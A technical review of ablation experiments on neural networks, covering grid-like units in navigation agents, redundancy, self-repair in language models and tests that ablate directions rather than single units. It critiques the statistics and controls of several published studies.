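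Two other experiments apply similar tests to different networks. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that disturbing the dimensions of a recurrent maze agent most closely correlated with behaviour doubled the path length and halved the success rate. *From Text to Space* (2025) ablates units in a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has to move through a grid described in text. The experiment silenced units whose activity correlated with the agent's position in every text format tested, and separately silenced units whose activity correlated with choosing a correct action.

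The study compared ablation with 100 trials of the intact model, but listed no condition that silenced a random set of units of equal size. That control matters more in a language model than in a small navigation agent, because ablation can damage the model's ability to write any answer at all. When the researchers silenced every unit linked to correct actions in one text format, the output became incoherent, so they stopped after ten trials. Incoherent output of this kind is not evidence about how the model represents the grid.

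## Removing grid-like and other spatially tuned units

Neuroscientists record cells in a rat's brain while it wanders around a box, and sort the cells by where the animal is when they fire. Researchers can also sort a network's hidden units this way and then remove one type. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, found that an agent reached its goal less often after losing its most grid-like units than after losing others. Later experiments on related networks have mostly found that units with a recognisable pattern matter no more than the rest.

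### Spatial tuning and the gridness score

A place cell fires in one part of the box, a border cell fires near the walls, and a head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction. A grid cell fires at many evenly spaced spots that form a triangular grid. To look for these patterns in a network, Banino and colleagues divided the floor into 32 by 32 squares and calculated each unit's average activity in every square.

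The gridness score measures how closely the resulting map matches a honeycomb, which looks the same after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The calculation first shifts the map across itself to find the distances and directions at which it repeats. It then takes a ring from that plot, rotates it, and correlates it with the unrotated ring:

$$G = \min(c_{60},\, c_{120}) - \max(c_{30},\, c_{90},\, c_{150})$$

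Here $c_\theta$ is the correlation after a rotation of $\theta$ degrees. Banino and colleagues tried rings of several sizes and kept the highest score. If the correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 at the other angles, the gridness is 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A pattern of squares would match itself at 90 degrees instead, so its score would be negative.

A unit counted as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.37. Only about 5% of maps exceeded this threshold after each unit's patches of activity were moved to random positions. A unit counted as tuned to head direction if it scored above 0.47 on a scale from 0, for a unit equally active in all directions, to 1, for a unit active in only one.

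A high gridness score, like a high rank from a probe, can't show that the policy uses the unit. The label "grid-like" may also be applied too loosely. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, mentions concerns that Banino and colleagues' units are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

An ablation can still show that such units matter, even if "grid-like" turns out to be a poor name for them.

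### Silencing part of the goal's code

Banino and colleagues built their agent from two recurrent networks. The grid network tracks the agent's position from its speed and turning, with occasional camera input. Of the 256 units in its output layer, 21.4% were grid-like. The policy LSTM, which chooses the actions, receives the output layer's current activity and the goal code, a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. The goal code also includes the activity of units that respond to borders and head direction.

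The hypothesis was that the policy compares the two codes to work out the distance and direction to the goal. Along a single line, one group of grid units might repeat every 30 cm and another every 50 cm. If the goal is 70 cm ahead, the codes differ by 10 cm in the first group (70 − 2 × 30) and by 20 cm in the second (70 − 50). No other distance below 150 cm gives both remainders, so the two groups together determine the distance.

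The agent searched a square arena for an unmarked goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a random spot, from which it could return to the goal. Banino and colleagues set 64 units of the goal code, a quarter of the total, to zero and ran 100 episodes of 5,400 steps. They left the current code intact.

| Units set to zero in the goal code | Average score | Correlation between decoded and true goal distance |
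|---|---|---|
| The 64 with the highest gridness | 126.1 | 0.38 |
| 64 at random | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| 64 patchy units that were not grid-like | 151.7 | Not given |

The patchy units, like the grid-like ones, were active in 3 to 13 separate places, but those places weren't arranged in a honeycomb. The agent scored 26.4 points lower with the most grid-like units removed than with the random set removed, a difference of between two and three arrivals per episode. A linear probe on the policy LSTM also recovered the distance to the goal less accurately. This fits the hypothesis, because the agent would have to calculate that distance in the policy LSTM.

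The effect size for the difference in scores is 0.38, which means that the difference is 0.38 times the typical spread between episodes. Banino and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but this is too narrow for 100 episodes per condition. The formula in their supplement gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{200}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.38^2}{400}} \approx 0.14$$

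where $d$ is the effect size and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of episodes. The interval should therefore run from about 0.10 to 0.66, and one gets the published interval only by leaving out the first term. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference ($p \approx 0.008$), but the true cost could be anywhere from about 7 to 46 points.

### Training with an incomplete code

An intact grid-cell agent scored 289 in the same arena, almost twice as much as the agent with a random quarter of its goal code silenced. But the two agents were also trained differently. According to the Methods section, Banino and colleagues trained the agent for the lesion experiment separately, setting a new random 20% of its goal code to zero every 100 training steps so that it could still navigate after the lesion. They report no score for this agent with a complete goal code, so nobody can tell how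 much of the gap comes from the lesion and how much from the different training.

This training helps because the policy often saw zeros in the goal code, so a zero is less likely to disrupt it merely by being unfamiliar. Banino and colleagues also suggest that the damage was fairly mild because the agent had a chance to learn to cope with missing units during training. That is plausible, but testing it would require the missing score.

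The training also makes the random and targeted lesions less comparable. A random 20% of the code includes about 13 of the 64 most grid-like units, so the agent often trained with some of them silenced, but almost certainly never with all 64 silenced at once. A random lesion at test time closely resembles a training mask. The patchy control doesn't solve this, because 174 units met its criteria and silencing 64 of them left 110 in place. A fairer control would remove nearly all the units of some other type.

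Banino and colleagues describe the control set that scored 152.5 as "non-grid units" in the main text but as a random 25% in the supplement. In the Methods section, they also describe it as random, except that they left out strong head-direction units to preserve the agent's sense of direction. A random quarter would include around 16 of the 64 most grid-like units, while a non-grid set would include few or none. The discrepancy matters little for the main result, because the patchy control contained no grid-like units and scored almost the same.

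The patchy control also left out head-direction units, which could matter more. Banino and colleagues don't mention excluding them from the targeted set, and in their earlier network, which had no policy, 11% of the grid-like units also responded to head direction. If the targeted set included such units, part of the damage might come from losing information about direction. Matching the sets for variance and outgoing weights would help here too.

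### A false goal, and an agent that never had the code

In another experiment, Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code instead of damaging it. After an agent had reached the goal six times, they swapped in the activity recorded at a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled around, although there was no goal there.

This is good evidence that the goal code is enough to set the agent's destination, provided the rest of the network works normally. A general disturbance might make an agent wander, but it wouldn't send it directly to the location the experimenters chose. However, they replaced all 256 units, so the result doesn't show that the grid-like ones determine the destination. If swapping only the grid-like units still sent the agent to the false goal, those units would be enough to redirect it.

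Banino and colleagues also report that "withholding" the goal code was very harmful. According to the supplement, they did this by training a new agent without the code, rather than by ablating a trained one. The new agent scored 123.2, not far above the 112.1 of a standard agent with no grid network.

| Experiment | Goal code during training | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Silence 64 units after training | A random 20% at zero | Does this policy depend on these units more than on others? |
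| Replace the whole code after training | Complete | Does the code determine where this policy goes? |
| Train without the code | None | Can an agent learn to do well without it? |

A trained policy might depend completely on the goal code even though a new agent could learn to do without it. The new agent still received the current position code when it reached the goal, so its policy LSTM could in principle have learned to remember that code. Its low score suggests that training didn't produce a good substitute, but doesn't show which units the original policy used.

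The score of 123.2 is also close to the 126.1 after the grid lesion. But the two scores come from agents with different training, so their similarity doesn't show that losing the grid-like quarter of the code is as bad as losing all of it.

### Knock-outs in networks that track position

Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, asked whether grid and border units matter more than units with no clear type. They used networks trained for path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements. These networks have no goal and choose no actions, so the experiment measured errors in estimated position, not failures to navigate.

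The researchers tested an LSTM and a simpler gated network called a UGRNN. From each, they removed units with a grid score above 0.3 and, separately, units with a border score above 0.5. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of units without a clear type, drawing 100 random samples. Although the grid units made up 21% to 24% of the layer and the border units 16% to 20%, performance fell by at most 1% to 4%.

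The difference between unit types was smaller still. When Nayebi and colleagues raised the thresholds to select only the clearest grid or border units, removing them did about as much harm as removing units of no clear type. With the low grid threshold, removing grid units did slightly more harm in the UGRNN, while removing the other units did slightly more in the LSTM.

This is evidence against a special role for grid units in these networks, but not very strong evidence. A higher threshold selects fewer units, and if removing a fifth of the layer barely matters, removing a smaller number of any type will probably have little effect. The result also doesn't contradict the lesion result in Banino and colleagues' agent. A network could track its position without relying much on grid units, while a policy that compares its position with a stored goal might rely on them heavily.

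Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network with 4,096 recurrent units to track its position in three environments. Removing the units with the highest grid scores did about as much harm as removing random ones, in line with the earlier knock-outs. The researchers also found a set of units that mattered much more to path integration.

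They then chose units by their activity as a group. They sorted the units into 18 clusters and found three, with 604 units in total, whose combined activity traced out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. As the simulated animal moved around the floor, the state of these units moved around the torus. Most of the units were active in parallel stripes across the floor, a pattern that gives a low grid score. Only 56 of them were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 expected by chance.

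Removing 50 of these units left the torus mostly intact. Removing 200, less than 5% of the network, destroyed it, and the network almost completely lost its ability to track position. Removing 200 random units left the torus in place.

Grid units can therefore look unimportant in a network that depends heavily on a small group of other units. Testing only the units with the highest grid scores would have missed that group. But the torus may not be the whole explanation, since two other clusters also had a clear effect on the position error.

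### Position without the tuned units

Luo, Mok and Love (2024) make a broader argument against spatial cell types in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They took pictures in a simulated laboratory, facing 24 directions at each of 289 positions, and passed them through image-recognition networks. Some networks had learned to recognise objects in photographs, while others had random weights. In both kinds, many units met the usual criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, and linear probes could estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall.

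So a unit can look spatially tuned even if its network has never learned to navigate, or has learned nothing at all. An untrained network is therefore as useful a baseline for tuning as for probe accuracy.

Luo and colleagues then left out the most strongly tuned units and trained new probes on the rest. The new probes performed almost as well as the original ones, and leaving out random units had a similar effect. Leaving out the units with the largest weights in the original probes reduced performance more, but new probes could still recover some spatial information without a large share of the units.

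This procedure trains a new probe, whereas an ablation leaves the policy's weights unchanged. For example, units A and B in an agent might both hold the distance to the target, while the policy uses only A. A new probe trained without A can learn to use B and do just as well. But if an experimenter sets A to zero in the agent, the policy loses the distance because it can't learn to use B. Luo and colleagues show that the remaining units still contain the information, but their networks have no policy that could use it.

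One reviewer makes much the same objection in the public reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. The reviewer argues that to show tuned units have no special role in spatial cognition, one would have to give the network a navigation task and then lesion those units. The reviewer adds that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is not surprising.

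Other objections concern the tuning itself. The walls in the simulated room looked different from different angles, so an apparent border unit might be responding to one view of a wall. Most of the tuned units also depended on the camera's direction, unlike many place cells in animals. Another reviewer points out that the analysis leaves out grid cells, so it can't show whether they are dispensable.

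That reviewer also objects that training the networks to predict position turned them into spatial systems. This objection is less convincing, because only the probes were trained to predict position, while the weights of the image networks stayed fixed. Luo and colleagues reply that their work is meant as a null hypothesis that anyone making claims about special cell types should have to reject, not as a model of the brain. Their results support that more modest claim well. The journal judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

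### Position units in a language model

The language-model experiment in *From Text to Space* silenced spatial units while the model chose its moves. The model had up to ten steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, described in text in one of six formats, such as coordinates or a drawing made of symbols. The main ablations targeted units that tracked the same thing in all six formats, since these were less likely to reflect the wording alone.

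No unit responded to the same single square in every format, so the model had no clear equivalent of a place cell. However, 448 units tracked the agent's horizontal position in every format and 258 tracked its vertical position. Another 286 indicated whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal. Setting these units to zero had little effect:

| Units set to zero | Trials | Success rate |
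|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59% |
| The 286 linked to correct moves | 100 | 55% |
| Those linked to position | 50 | 62% |

With so few trials, moderate damage could easily go unnoticed. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from −18 to +10 percentage points for the units linked to correct moves, and from −14 to +20 for the position units. In a separate set of 100 trials with the same format, the intact model succeeded 66% of the time. This differs from its success rate in the original trials by more than the change from either ablation.

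The 286 units are also only about 0.2% of those examined, whereas Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the goal code. Every ablation trial used the same coordinate format, and the targeted sets did not include units that carry spatial information only in that format, so the model could still use them. The paper suggests that these units are enough to solve the task, which would explain the small effect. To test this, the units linked to correct moves in that format were removed, but they made up 59.7% of the total, so the model produced only incoherent output. Removing only those in the middle layers had the same result. A better test would remove much smaller sets of these format-specific units.

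## Reading a small effect: unused, duplicated or distributed information

When an agent navigates almost as well without a set of units, the policy may have no use for the information that a probe found in them. But there are at least five other explanations, and several can be true at once. Each predicts a different result in some further experiment:

| Explanation | Example for target distance | Result that would support it |
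|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't use the information | Some units copy the distance from the sensor but affect no action | A false distance reading doesn't change what the intact agent does |
| Other units duplicate it | Two groups of units each hold the distance | Removing either group does little, but removing both does a lot |
| Many units each carry a little of it | Hundreds of units vary slightly with distance | Damage grows gradually as more units go, in almost any order |
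| Later parts of the network compensate | Other units change their output once the distance is missing | Holding those units at their original values makes the damage worse |
| New observations restore it | The position sensor supplies the distance again one step later | Interrupting the sensor makes the ablation harmful |
| The episodes didn't require it | Every target is in view from the start | The same ablation does harm in harder episodes |

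### Two units and their combinations

Take an agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes when intact and in 20% when it has lost both unit A and unit B. The units could work together in several ways:

| | Either unit is enough | The policy needs both | Each adds its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success with only one of them | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Success with neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
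| Cost of removing one unit from the intact agent | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Average cost over both removal orders | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If either unit is enough, an experimenter who removes one unit at a time will see no effect and may dismiss both. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this with an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for a missing colleague, but the loss of the whole section would be obvious.

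Averaging over removal orders, as Shapley values do, shows that A and B matter, but not whether the policy needs both or can work with either one. When either is enough, removing the first unit has no effect and removing the second lowers performance by 0.70. When the policy needs both, the first removal causes the entire 0.70 drop. Each unit goes first in half of the orders, so its average effect is 0.35 in both cases.

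One therefore needs the results for sets of units, and not only one score per unit. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes such data with a function $v(S)$, the performance when only the elements in $S$ are intact. For two units, the interaction is

$$I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two units is the policy's score with both intact, minus its score with each ablated alone, plus its score with both ablated. If either unit is enough, this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. It is +0.7 if the policy needs both units, and 0 if each adds its own share to the score.

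A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all would still miss information held in three copies, because the policy could use the third copy when the other two are removed. It takes fewer tests to remove every unit that the probe can use and then restore them in small groups. If restoring any one of several groups brings the success rate back, those groups duplicate each other.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show that removing neurons one at a time can be badly misleading, even in a tiny network. Their network played Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions. Silencing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, but the same neuron ranked first when they removed neurons in many different combinations and calculated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

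Cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, but silencing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did no visible harm. A neuron that keeps sending faulty signals is probably worse here than one that sends none. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs in which removing a second neuron repaired the damage from removing the first. A small effect can therefore also come from helpful and harmful effects that cancel out.

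### A little information in many units

Suppose that $n$ units each carry the same weak signal $s$ plus independent noise of size $\sigma$, and that the policy averages them. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(n) = \frac{s\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SNR}(0.9\,n)}{\mathrm{SNR}(n)} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$$

Removing 10% of the units lowers the ratio by only about 5%, removing half lowers it by 29%, and removing 90% lowers it by 68%. Dwivedi and colleagues found little effect when they removed a random 10% of an agent's units, but the policy could still have relied heavily on a code of this kind.

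If the units share some of their noise, ablating even a large number of them may have no noticeable effect. With 500 units and a correlation of 0.1 between the noise in any two of them, removing half lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 1%. The shared noise was already the main limit on accuracy, and averaging more units can't reduce it.

But spreading information widely doesn't guarantee a small effect. The formula assumes that the policy averages only the units that remain, whereas the weights of a trained policy are fixed. If its distance estimate is a sum over all the units and the experimenter holds 10% of them at their means, the estimate becomes

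$$\hat d = 0.9\,d + 0.1\,\bar d$$

where $d$ is the true distance and $\bar d$ is the average distance in the recordings. With an average of 5 metres, an agent that is 0.2 metres from its target will behave as if it were 0.68 metres away, and may never stop. The same ablation would hardly affect a choice between left and right, which depends mainly on the sign of the sum.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a recurrent navigation network rebuilt from only the strongest components of its recurrent weight matrix. A few components were enough for the network to collect rewards. But even with 64, a decoder could recover less than 70% of the variance in location, and the routes were much less efficient, especially without a cue. Both measures kept improving as weaker components were added back. The experiment changed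 weights rather than activity, but it suggests that a navigation network can depend on many components that would each look dispensable.

### Zeroing blocks of a control policy

The effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the layer, as Meyes and colleagues found in control agents with a first layer of 400 units and a second of 300. They zeroed a block of neighbouring units, moved the block along by ten units for each new test, and repeated this with larger blocks.

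| Task | Blocks in the first layer | Blocks in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Return falls slowly and steadily as blocks grow | Return drops suddenly, even for small blocks |
| Swing up a pendulum | Return falls slowly and steadily as blocks grow | Little loss for blocks of up to a third of the layer |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Generally no loss for blocks of up to half the layer | Return drops suddenly, even for small blocks |

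Of the three tasks, the first layer matters most in the two that involve swinging something up, and the second layer matters most in the two that involve a cart. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the layers represent these two skills. The table is consistent with that, but three tasks are limited evidence for it.

They offer two explanations for why removing some blocks did no harm. The network may have had spare capacity that it never used, or other units may have held the same information. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, because each ablation removes only a block of neighbouring units. If units 50 and 350 were copies of each other, no block of 120 units would contain both. Units in such a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so we have no reason to expect copies to be neighbours.

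The average over blocks can also hide a few vital units. In the first layer of the agent that swung up a pole on a cart, zeroing either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. Each block is only 5% of the layer, and zeroing many other blocks of that size did little harm. These agents have no memory, so the results don't show how long a recurrent agent could manage without part of its hidden state.

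### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze network studied by Mini and colleagues is a better example of duplicated information. Halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of these channels the high values move with the cheese.

Swapping in activity from another maze changed the agent's choice at a fork far more often if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze. An appendix adds a control with 11 other channels, and measures the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

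| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the other maze made a difference only for the 11 tracking channels, as expected if the policy reads the cheese's position from those channels. But the difference is small, and the tracking channels had a larger effect than the others even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts, but point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

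In an earlier account of the same work, Mini and colleagues describe setting channel 55, one of the 11, to zero in dozens of mazes. This made the agent only slightly less inclined to seek the cheese. Raising a single number in the channel to 5.5 had a larger effect, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Duplication would explain both results. Suppose an agent stops if either of two units signals that the target is near. Removing one unit changes nothing, because the other still triggers the stop. Forcing one unit to signal "near" when the target is far makes the agent stop at once. Setting a unit to a false value can therefore reveal that the policy uses it, even when removing it does no harm. However, the researchers chose the value 5.5 because it worked well, so the result may exaggerate how strongly the channel steers the agent in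 ordinary mazes.

They also compared ways of directing the agent to each square of a maze. They scored each method by the geometric mean of the agent's per-step probabilities of taking the direct path to the square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The ten extra channels added little, which again suggests duplication. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

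However, the channels are not exact copies. Editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, and later layers seemed to use it differently from channel 55. A probe might recover the cheese's position equally well from either channel, but that wouldn't make them interchangeable for the policy.

### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also do less damage than expected because other parts of the network change their output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that the model could complete with a fact, such as an athlete's sport.

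They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

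This was partly because, when McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later attention layer often added more to the preferred word's score. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally subtract from that score also subtracted less. Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the score would lower it by only 0.3.

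Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads (parts of an attention layer) on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the loss. Some of it came from normalization, a step in which the model divides its activity by its overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies what remains. They roughly estimated that this alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

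More recent work questions whether the other components react to the loss at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later unit $r$ closely followed a straight line:

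$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a constant. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 units already counteract the signal in the intact model, and they stop doing so when the signal is removed.

The same could happen in a navigation policy. Suppose a distance unit adds 2.0 to the score for stopping, and another unit reads the distance unit's output and subtracts 1.4. Removing the distance unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6, even though no other unit has taken over the distance unit's function.

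Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question and chose units that were linked to words about truth, so the share of opposing units may not be typical. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two studies used different tasks and measurements.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this kind of compensation in a trained navigation policy as of late 2026. It also has fewer ways to occur in the small recurrent agents. Their action layer reads the hidden state directly, so if the experimenter changes only the copy sent to the action layer, no later layer can compensate within that step. Any compensation has to come through the memory at later steps or through what the agent sees next. To test the memory route, one could replay recorded observations through the damaged network, once with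 the other units free to change and once with them held at their original values. If the action probabilities change more when the other units are held, those units were compensating.

The control agents of Meyes and colleagues have normalization in both layers, so the second layer may have offset some of the damage to the first. Meyes and colleagues did not test this.

A closer case is the controller in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (Mallik and Ching, 2025). They built it to move a point mass and to balance a pendulum on a cart, and it could still do its task after losing some of its units before, during or after learning. But they designed its equations to spread control over many units, so this result doesn't show that a navigation policy will learn to compensate for lost units through ordinary training.

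### Agents trained with dropout

Some agents are trained with dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's units to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

The two-unit example shows why this favors duplication. Suppose that each unit is missing 20% of the time, independently of the other, and that a missing unit stays missing for a whole episode. If either unit is enough, the agent lacks the information only when both are missing, which happens 4% of the time. Its expected success rate is 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.87. If the policy needs both units, it has them only 64% of the time, and the expected rate is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.65. Training will therefore tend to favor the policy with duplicates, even though the two policies are equally good when nothing is missing.

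Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, used 20% dropout to train a robot to guide a metal loop along a curved wire. They divided one layer into ten groups of units and removed each group in turn, in five separately trained agents. Only a few groups changed the robot's chosen movement by much, and no single removal eliminated any movement. One would expect this result from dropout, but the experiment had no agents trained without it for comparison. It also measured the network's output only on a fixed set of images, so it can't show how well the robot would have followed the wire after a removal.

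Networks can also learn to compensate for ablated parts without dropout, as the model in *The Hydra Effect* did. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network and so reward it for working without them, but they did not test this.

An agent trained with dropout also rarely has to act without one particular set of units. If five units hold the same information and each is missing 20% of the time, all five are missing together in only 0.03% of training steps. The agent could perform well under almost any random ablation and still fail when an experimenter removes those five. Banino and colleagues' agent was trained in a similar way, with random parts of its goal code missing. For such agents, a harmless random ablation is particularly weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the information.

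### New observations and easy episodes

A navigation agent receives new information at every step, which can restore lost memory even if no other units store it. To test whether this explains a small effect, the experimenter can interrupt the relevant sensor for a few steps in both the intact and the ablated agent. The intact agent is needed for comparison because losing the sensor will do some harm by itself.

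Suppose that losing the position sensor for ten steps lowers the intact agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, and the ablated agent's from 89% to 35%. The ablation then lowers success by one percentage point when the sensor works throughout and by 45 points when it is interrupted. The agent evidently relies on the ablated units to get through the interruption, though it barely needs them the rest of the time.

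In other cases, the task may not need the information. Conrad and colleagues checked whether their drone task required memory by training a second policy without any. Its success rate levelled off at about 10% with three other aircraft, while the recurrent policy passed 75% at every stage of training, up to ten aircraft. Ablating memory units could therefore well harm performance in this task. The comparison doesn't show which units hold the important memories, or that every flight depends on them.

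The same check is possible without training another agent. If ablating 20 memory units does no harm, the experimenter can reset the whole hidden state at every step in the same episodes before drawing strong conclusions. If the agent still does well, the episodes hardly test its memory, and the experimenter needs harder ones.

### What survival allows one to claim

Suppose holding 20 units at their means turns 30 of 1,000 episodes from successes into failures and 28 from failures into successes. The success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.3. The experimenter can reasonably claim that this policy doesn't need the normal variation of these 20 units to succeed in episodes like these, and that any drop in the success rate is probably below two points. This is enough to reject the idea that the policy depends on this particular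 set of units.

Units whose ablation has a small effect may still matter in the intact agent. They may influence every turn it makes, with other units compensating once they are ablated, or they may affect collisions without changing the success rate. The result also may not hold in larger buildings, or for another agent with the same training when its own top 20 units are ablated.

The claim that a policy makes no use of the target's distance is much stronger, and ablating 20 units cannot establish it. When the information comes from a sensor, changing the sensor's readings is a more direct test and doesn't require knowing which units carry the information. The experimenter can subtract 3 metres from every distance reading and let the intact agent navigate. If the agent then stops 3 metres short of the target, the policy uses the distance, and the ablation left enough of that information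 in place for the agent to succeed.

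## Testing directions and whole memory states instead of single units

If a policy spreads its estimate of the target's distance over hundreds of units, removing a few units will erase little of that estimate, while removing many will also erase a lot of other information. The experimenter can instead remove one combination of all the units, or replace the entire memory state.

### Removing one direction

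Each weighted sum that the action layer computes measures how far the hidden state lies along some direction in a 512-dimensional space, and that direction need not line up with any single unit. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, then $v \cdot h$ is the hidden state's component along it, and one can replace that component with any value $c$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v + c\,v$$

Setting $c$ to zero removes the component, an operation called projection. As with units, $c$ can also be set to the component's average or its value in another episode. Zeroing unit $i$ is the special case in which $c$ is zero and $v$ is 1 for unit $i$ and 0 for all others.

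Suppose two units encode the target's distance $d$ and its sideways offset $s$, both measured from their averages. Unit A equals $d + s$ and unit B equals $d - s$, so the policy can recover the distance as (A + B)/2 and the offset as (A − B)/2. If the target is 3 metres farther away and 1 metre further right than average, A is 4 and B is 2.

| Intervention | A | B | Distance the policy recovers | Offset the policy recovers |
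|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Set A to zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Set B to zero | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing A puts the target on the wrong side, so the agent may turn the wrong way. An experimenter could mistake that error for an effect of losing the distance. Zeroing B doubles the offset. Removing the direction sets the distance to its average and leaves the offset unchanged.

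The result is this clean only because the policy reads the two facts along perpendicular directions. If it reads another fact along a direction $w$, removing $v$ lowers that reading by $(v \cdot h)(v \cdot w)$. When $v$ and $w$ are 45 degrees apart, $v \cdot w$ is about 0.71, so the ablation does a lot of unintended damage.

### Finding the right direction

The weights of a linear probe give a direction, but the policy may use a different one. Suppose unit A holds the distance plus some unrelated activity, $d + n$, and unit B holds only the unrelated activity, $n$. The best linear probe is A − B, which equals $d$ exactly. Removing its direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, leaves both units at $n + d/2$. The old probe now returns zero for every state, but a policy that reads only unit A still receives half the distance signal. A new probe trained on the altered states would show that the distance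 is still there.

Random directions are the usual control, but, like random units, they are a weak one. A random direction in 512 dimensions contains on average 1/512 of the hidden state's total variance, so removing it will usually do almost nothing. Directions similar to the probe's in variance and in effect on the action scores make a fairer comparison.

### A maze solver that can spare the probe's directions

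In the maze network studied by Rodrigues and Kang, a probe's direction mattered very little, even though the states containing it mattered a great deal. The network receives a complete 30-by-30 maze and draws a route over 16 rounds of refinement. It carries two states from round to round, and updates the low-level state more often than the high-level one.

Removing the probes' directions did as little harm as removing the same number of random directions. But ablating the whole high-level state in every round reduced the share of valid routes by 32.5 percentage points, and ablating the low-level state reduced it by 8.5 points.

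Rodrigues and Kang then swapped in states from a different maze, and the low-level state now mattered more, reversing the earlier order. Swapping the low-level state lowered performance by 43 to 56 points in the later rounds, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the final round, when it lowered performance by 26 points. A plausible reason is that the network receives the maze again at every update and can rebuild a missing low-level state, whereas a swapped one gives it a wrong route. Probe accuracy would not have predicted this result, since a probe for whether the route was valid scored 95.7% on the high-level state and 92.1% on the low-level one.

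The probes' directions may have had so little effect because the network does not need to work out whether a route is valid, since validity is a property of the finished answer. Both states also carry the information, so removing it from one could leave a usable copy in the other.

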